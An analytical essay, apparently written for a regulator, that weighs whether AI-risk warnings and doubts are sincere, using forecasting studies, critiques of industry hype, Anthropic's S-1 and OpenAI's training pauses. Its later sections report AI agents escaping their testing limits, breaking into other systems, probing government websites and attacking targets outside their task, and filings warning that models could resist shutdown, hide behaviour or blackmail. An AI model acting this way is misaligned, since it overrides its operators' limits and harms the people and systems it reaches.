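Bengio's record raises a problem of wording. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, point out that in a 2023 article he seems to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. A disaster that killed a million people would be a catastrophe, but humanity would survive it. If the regulator wants to know whether Bengio has changed his mind, she first has to find out which of these he was predicting. Swoboda and colleagues find the same looseness among critics of the warnings, which makes it poor evidence of alarmism. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about these risks, and the paper says so.)

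The international panel that Bengio led in 2025 was more careful, and found only partial evidence about loss of human control. A person can consistently think that the evidence is partial and the danger is serious. Other experts also shaped the report, so its caution may be theirs as much as his, as may have been true of Wakefield and his co-authors. I found no forecast by Bengio alone that has since come due, and no finding that he says would reassure him. The verdict on him is "undetermined" because the form has gaps, and nothing in it counts against him.

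### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, had brought the two sides together before most of this happened, in a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists were more worried than generalists, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion did little to change either group's views.

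In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people, and only on AI risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, as they report in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting events. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their forecasts the most.

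| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being because of AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

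Many participants said the arguments weren't why their numbers had moved. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so they hadn't simply misunderstood one another.

Both sides expected very capable AI this century. They disagreed about how long AI would then take to far exceed people at everything, how often such systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species drove others extinct, as people did with many large mammals.

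One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics unmoved by theory said a demonstration would worry them, and concerned participants said years without one would reassure them. But Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair by only about 1.2 points. The 2025 workshop had the same difficulty.

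Part of the reason is arithmetic. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Few findings before 2030 could be that strong, so he can stay near his starting point in good faith. Scholars in other fields often don't move much either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of people who had taken part in such projects, about 34% said that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and the rest called it complicated.

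The design has weaknesses. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports work on AI risk, paid for the project, and its staff helped find the concerned participants. Most of the sceptics were generalists, while all the concerned participants were specialists, so nobody can tell how much of the gap came from profession. The sceptics also put in more time, a median of 80 hours against 31. The study was later peer reviewed and published as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration* (2025), and the subtitle describes the result fairly.

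### What a larger panel thought in 2026

The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), based on answers from May and June, the median expert gave these chances that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years:

| Catastrophe by | If AI progresses slowly to 2030 | If it progresses rapidly |
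|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a fivefold difference. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the difference for 2030 is about twelvefold. These figures shouldn't be compared directly with those from 2023, because the event and the people are different.

The panel considers smaller disasters much more likely. Experts put the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62%, superforecasters at 70%, and the public at 35%. Assuming that AGI arrives this century, the median expert predicted 2050 and superforecasters predicted 2047.

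The regulator can compare a speaker's estimate with the spread of opinion on the panel. Estimates of a 1% and a 10% chance of catastrophe both fall within the ordinary range, so a speaker who gives either one is not exaggerating or inventing doubt. A speaker who says the risk is zero or that disaster is certain claims to know more than the panel does.

Panels also change their minds. Both experts and superforecasters expected AI to matter more by 2040 than they had nine months earlier, and the superforecasters moved further. Readers had complained about how the Forecasting Research Institute described answers to a question in which panellists predicted one another's votes, and commenters on its post *Introducing LEAP* thanked it for revising both the report and the post.

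### Facts, causes and forecasts

Koçak and colleagues looked for the premises that divide optimists and pessimists about AI risk. They took 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026, and used several language models to break each guest's remarks about AI risk into premises. Each premise was a claim about the present, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value. They then paired optimists with pessimists and identified where their premises contradicted each other, separating out the "root" disagreements that would remain if all the others were resolved. For existential risk, they compared 9,182 pairs.

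| Kind of premise | Share of what the speakers said | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the present | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions account for the small remainder. The speakers talked mostly about facts but disagreed mostly about causes and the future. Koçak and colleagues compared LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligent AI. They found that both men regarded extinction as unacceptable but disagreed about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure.

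The dispute over AI risk, unlike the one over smoking, is mostly about questions on which specialists have no established finding to deny. Values seem to matter more in the debate about AI companions, where guests tended to argue over what a good human relationship is, but that part of the sample was too small to be sure of the difference.

The method can't detect a liar, because it assumes that speakers mean to be coherent, which Koçak and colleagues note isn't the same as being honest. Someone manufacturing doubt could go on a podcast and give the same premises as LeCun. The regulator would have to catch him from his finances or from what he told other audiences. The study also used language models from companies with a stake in the debate, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and two people checked the results for only thirty speakers.

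### Error and bad faith

Honest people often get AI wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 2022 tournament on the 38 questions that have resolved since. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups overestimated green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and specialists expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

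Forecasters then made the opposite mistake about AI in their 2025 forecasts. On average, they expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They had underestimated progress on one question and overestimated it on another, and no sponsor would have gained from both errors. If sincere forecasters miss this often, a miss is about as likely from them as from people manufacturing doubt. Its likelihood ratio is then near 1, and the regulator can infer almost nothing about motive from it.

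She also learns less from it about the long run than she might hope. In the tournament, accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with how much existential risk a person expected. People can agree about the next test results and still disagree about what follows. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* explains that someone may expect human-level AI to arrive late, whatever the scores, because he thinks tests are a poor guide to it. Narayanan and Kapoor hold this view.

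Repeated errors in one direction deserve more attention. They may come from a mistaken theory, as with Jeffreys and continental drift, so the regulator should look at what the researcher does after each one. The AI Futures Project published its misses with the figures and revised its predicted dates. Deleting the 85% prediction or grading only the revenue forecast would have been a bad sign. It would have been worse if Kokotajlo had told donors to expect AGI in 2027 in the same month that he gave other forecasters a median of 2035.

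Doubters could fail in similar ways. Narayanan and Kapoor would look insincere if strong AGI arrived in 2030 and they denied ever having said that this would mean their view had failed. Marcus would look insincere if he rewrote the list of tasks after a system had solved five of them, and LeCun would if a memo showed him warning Meta's managers about a danger while he was dismissing it on podcasts. No such memo or rewriting has come to light. Hidden payment from a company with a stake would count against any of them more than an open salary does.

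Other people can also use a researcher's sincere doubt insincerely. A company that opposes reporting rules might quote Narayanan and Kapoor saying that AI's effects will be gradual. The regulator should then ask why the company left out that Narayanan and Kapoor want the reports.

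## Testing the charge that AI companies manufacture alarm

A company can use researchers' warnings for its own ends, just as it can use their doubts. Critics accuse AI companies of doing this on a large scale. They say executives talk about human extinction or superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) to attract money, get rules that suit them, and draw attention away from the harm their products already do. Alarm is manufactured when an interested party deliberately invents or exaggerates a danger.

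The accusation combines two claims, that the company profits from the warning and that the warning is false, and a regulator has to check them separately. A company can profit from a true warning, just as locksmiths profit from a justified fear of burglars.

### Three versions of the charge

The bluntest version of the charge comes from Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that monitors automated decision-making. He argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that tobacco companies called for more research, whereas AI companies point to future threats, which even the nuclear industry never did.

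His evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, which Kayser-Bril says none of them observed. European politicians were then negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination and deepfakes. Official lists of AI risks from the US in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not mention the collapse of society. By September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating words from a statement on extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in May. She then praised the American companies' voluntary rules, and a few months later, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

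The sequence fits Kayser-Bril's account, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gave officials a new reason to think about powerful AI. The moratorium letter is weaker evidence than it seems, because the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic didn't sign it. Academics also signed the May statement. Kayser-Bril doesn't claim to have found a plan. He thinks executives more likely noticed that the message worked and continued with it.

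*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) tries to explain why hype about artificial general intelligence (AGI) works. Ordinary hype promises a product soon, and people lose interest when it disappoints. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some vague date, so nobody can check the promise and investors keep paying. The paper lists nine kinds of uncertainty about AGI, from what the term means to whether AGI might kill everyone, and illustrates them with statements by industry leaders. It treats fears of extinction as "wishful worries", imagined threats that overshadow urgent problems and let executives pose as guardians.

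The best examples concern money. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, partly to pursue a technology that has no agreed definition. Its CEO, Sam Altman, profits from both the problem and the remedy because he is also behind Worldcoin, which sells an identity system for a world changed by AI.

The examples show that vagueness can be advantageous, but the paper doesn't explain how its author chose them, and a different selection might have supported a different conclusion. The paper also wrongly places the March 2023 letter six days after Altman's Senate testimony of May 2023. More seriously, its argument assumes AGI isn't feasible. Even the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration expected very capable AI this century. If they are right, a warning about such systems needn't be a fiction.

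*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) uses the sociologist Stanley Cohen's account of a moral panic, in which journalists sensationalise a minor incident, public figures condemn a marginal group, and the controls that follow outlast the fear. Luccioni and LaCroix think AI has produced an inverted panic, in which the people selling the product spread the fear. A company that announces its product could end civilisation is also telling investors how powerful the product is. Strict licensing could then burden small competitors more than big laboratories, depending on how lawmakers design it.

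A fear is a panic only if it exceeds the danger. To show that fear of AI does, Luccioni and LaCroix list frightening headlines but don't estimate the danger, and their evidence of exaggerated fears is about AI companions. They also acknowledge that some of the field's most revered researchers have warned of existential risk.

The critics disagree about what the companies want. Kayser-Bril thinks alarm helped them avoid rules, while Luccioni and LaCroix think it can help them get rules that hurt smaller rivals. Different companies may want different things. But if a strict law and a weak law both count as victories for the alarmists, no outcome could disprove the theory. The regulator should ask the critics, too, what would change their minds.

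### Reversing the signs

Most of the signs still work when the danger is exaggerated, but she has to look for different things.

| Sign | Manufactured doubt | Manufactured alarm |
|---|---|---|
| State of the science | The company calls an established finding uncertain | The company gives a danger more certainty, or an earlier date, than specialists do |
| Venues | It accepts the danger in private and doubts it in public | It sounds alarmed in public and calm in private |
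| Money | It gains when people feel safe | It may gain when people are afraid, but may also lose customers and face stricter rules |
| What would settle the question | It names no result that would prove harm | It names no result that would reassure it |
| Changing with the evidence | It dismisses studies that find harm | It ignores tests that find no danger |

Financial motives are harder to interpret for AI companies than they were for tobacco companies. Fear of smoking never helped sell cigarettes, but an AI company's warning may impress one investor and scare off another.

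An exaggerated forecast can also go unrefuted for longer than an exaggerated doubt. Deaths from smoking kept accumulating while tobacco companies denied the cause, but a disaster that hasn't happened by 2035 may still happen in 2050. The regulator should therefore ask whether a company acts as if it believes its own warnings. This test can also mislead her, because a sincere company may keep building for fear that a careless rival would otherwise take the lead, and an insincere company can give the same excuse. Acts that burden the company whatever its rivals do, such as letting in outside inspectors, are better evidence.

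### Anthropic's warnings to the public and to investors

In September 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a conference that there was a 25% chance of AI going "really, really badly", according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He meant anything from destabilising society to existential threats. A year later he published an essay urging the industry to slow down. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its S-1, the document a US company must publish before it first sells shares to the public. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warned there of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

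The public and investors therefore heard a similar warning, but its appearance in the S-1 proves little. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News's *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose long lists of risks. Shareholders can sue if a company leaves out a serious risk, but they have little reason to complain if it includes an unnecessary one.

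Anthropic's lawyers also had to consider what its own staff had said on record. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, had put the chance that AI could kill humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Before the S-1 became public, the news site The State of AI noted that his estimate would contradict any filing that underplayed the danger. Sincere and insincere companies in this position would both have printed the warning, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

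The length of the warnings is slightly more informative. Mint's *AI could resist shutdown, hide behaviour or ‘blackmail’ humans* reports that Anthropic gave about 80 of the 261 pages in its main prospectus to risks (31%). SpaceX, which owns xAI, had given 38 of 277 (14%). The difference might reflect Anthropic's candour, or only more cautious lawyers.

The wording of Anthropic's S-1 is less alarming than Amodei's speeches. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a blogger who takes the danger seriously, finds that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. A passage in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* fits his description, because Anthropic attributes the concerns there to people "both within our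 organization" and outside it, without adopting them as its own view.

Anthropic sounds more alarmed on stage than in its S-1, for which it is legally liable, and the regulator would expect this gap if the alarm were manufactured. Mowshowitz instead concludes that the S-1 understates a real danger to make the company look normal to investors. To choose between these readings, the regulator would need Anthropic's private estimates, such as what it has told its board, but she has not found them.

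### The dropped pledge

Anthropic's safety rules, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy without that promise. Under the new version it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*.

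Anthropic gained from the change, because its income depends on new models. It has said so in a filing to investors, Hindustan Times reports in *May resist shutdown, mimic blackmail, hide info*. It also disclosed that safety work used about 6% of its research computing power in one week in July. Nobody has said what share a sincerely worried company would devote to safety, and one week is a small sample, but 6% is hard to reconcile with a 25% chance of things going very badly. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's business plan centers on having AI improve itself. In the investor filing, Anthropic warned that a model could pass on flaws to its successors that would be "difficult to detect or remediate".

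The new rule is weaker evidence of good faith than the old one. A regulator could in principle have checked whether the safeguards were adequate, but she can't easily tell how far ahead a company is, and under the new rule a company in a close race never has to stop. Dropping the pledge doesn't show that the danger is invented, though. If the pledge had been only advertising, Anthropic could have kept it until somebody asked it to pause. Dropping it openly suggests that the company expected to have to honour it and didn't want to.

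Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and Nolan reports that the two sides are still in court. The refusal shows that Anthropic will give up business over a principle, but that principle concerns misuse by governments, not extinction. Anthropic has also agreed to give outside evaluators a permanent place inside the company, which means giving up some secrecy whatever its rivals do. But Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as saying that Anthropic won't slow down alone, and it released a new model, Opus 5.5, in the same month as Amodei's essay.

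### Did alarm raise the money?

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) puts the sum raised at $81.3 billion. A critic could call that proof that alarm attracts investors.

SpaceX raised about $86 billion in June after devoting less than half as much of its prospectus to risk as Anthropic did, according to L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Investors had also seen Anthropic's first-half revenue grow from $1.2 billion to $16.3 billion. Saini and Wang, in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, report that some investors cut their valuation from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October, after the company showed them financial details, though the extinction warning had been in the news since September. Investors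 seem to have based their valuations on the company's finances, but two companies can't show how much alarm helped Anthropic in the years when it was small and its reputation for safety set it apart.

### OpenAI's pauses

Altman said in September 2026 that safety concerns would keep OpenAI from listing its shares that year. He called even a 10% risk of human extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable". He may not have meant the 10% as his own estimate, and the regulator should ask him whether he did. The figure is at least ten times the median probability that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave for a smaller catastrophe by 2030.

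OpenAI gave up little by postponing the listing, since it still expected to list by early 2027. Saini and Wang report that volatile markets were leading other companies to delay too.

OpenAI gave up more when it stopped work. In August it paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until the end of the month, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, after its agents had probed US government websites, it said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, the Associated Press reported. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

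The delays helped OpenAI's competitors. They are good evidence that OpenAI believed its models were hard to control, since a company that had invented the danger to attract investors is unlikely to have withheld a product over it. They are weaker evidence of what it believes about extinction, because a company can withhold a product it can't control without expecting the technology to end the world. OpenAI also had legal reasons to stop agents that had been entering government websites, whether or not anyone at the company worried about the long term.

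Sam Altman called for licensing in 2023 and later backed away from it, which doesn't fit the idea that AI companies raise alarm to win favourable rules. A company using fear to win licensing rules that protected it would have kept asking for them.

### Warnings from people with less to gain

The rule for discounting testimony from interested parties applies to warnings too, but some warnings come from outside the companies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, before either company existed. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, who are university scientists, have warned about extinction. Academics aren't always independent of the industry, though. Belsunces Gonçalves points out that the Future of Life Institute, which published the moratorium letter, had received generous funding from Musk.

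Government tests support a narrower warning. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The model attacked targets outside its task without being asked in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Outside evaluators, including METR, also confirmed in 2026 that AI agents had escaped the limits set for them during testing and broken into another organisation's systems.

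Luccioni and LaCroix object that calling the agents "rogue" presents OpenAI's security failures as quirks of the software. They have a point about responsibility, because OpenAI built the barriers that failed, but the agents also had to get through them. The incidents are both a present harm and a small example of what people fear from future models, so it is hard to argue that attention to future risks takes attention from present harms.

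Former employees know what their colleagues said in private and no longer need to please them. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the leading laboratories are "gambling with our lives". According to NDTV, he left before his shares in the company had vested, so quitting cost him money. His warning was also poor advertising for Anthropic, because he was accusing the company. But one resignation is weak evidence of how common his view is. Reporters write about researchers who leave in fear, but seldom about those who leave for a better salary and aren't worried.

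### Replies and verdicts

Amodei has answered the charge that he exaggerates the risk to help his business. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, he says that some of his concerns "just can be verified now" and that others depend on the future. The first claim is fair for failures of control, which outsiders have now seen. He has also set a rough deadline for one forecast by saying that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. He has given neither a deadline for extinction nor a way to verify that risk now, and the regulator would enter "not found" for any result that would lower his 25% estimate.

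Critics can reply that sincerity doesn't matter, since a sincere warning can still crowd out other subjects. Michael Hiltzik, the *L.A. Times* columnist, makes this argument and adds that AI's promoters hope for the distraction. Anthropic did tell investors about present harms, including risks to children and to users' mental health, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. But critics worry about politicians and the press, who don't get their ideas from prospectuses. To support the charge, critics would need to show that lawmakers spent less time on discrimination or deepfakes because they were discussing extinction. Kayser-Bril's dates suggest this, but neither he nor the academic critics measured it.

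| Part of the charge | Does the company profit? | Is the claim false? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm attracts investors | Perhaps, but SpaceX raised as much with less of it | Profit can't settle this | Undetermined |
| Alarm wins favourable rules | Large developers could gain from licensing, and all of them from voluntary rules | Profit can't settle this | Plausible for some companies, but their aims conflict and have changed |
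| Alarm hides present harms | Yes, if it works | Present harms are real, which doesn't make future ones imaginary | Unproven |
| Loss of control is a fiction | | No. Outside evaluators have confirmed small cases | Rejected |
| Companies overstate the chance of extinction | | Some figures are far above the expert median, but nobody can check them yet | Undetermined |
| Companies don't believe their warnings | | | OpenAI and Anthropic: sincere about today's control problems, undetermined about extinction |

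As a listed company, Anthropic has to file regular reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which will provide more evidence. Each annual report must describe the company's main risks. The regulator can compare those descriptions with what Amodei says in public in the same months, and she can watch whether his warnings get stronger when the company needs money or when its own test results get worse.
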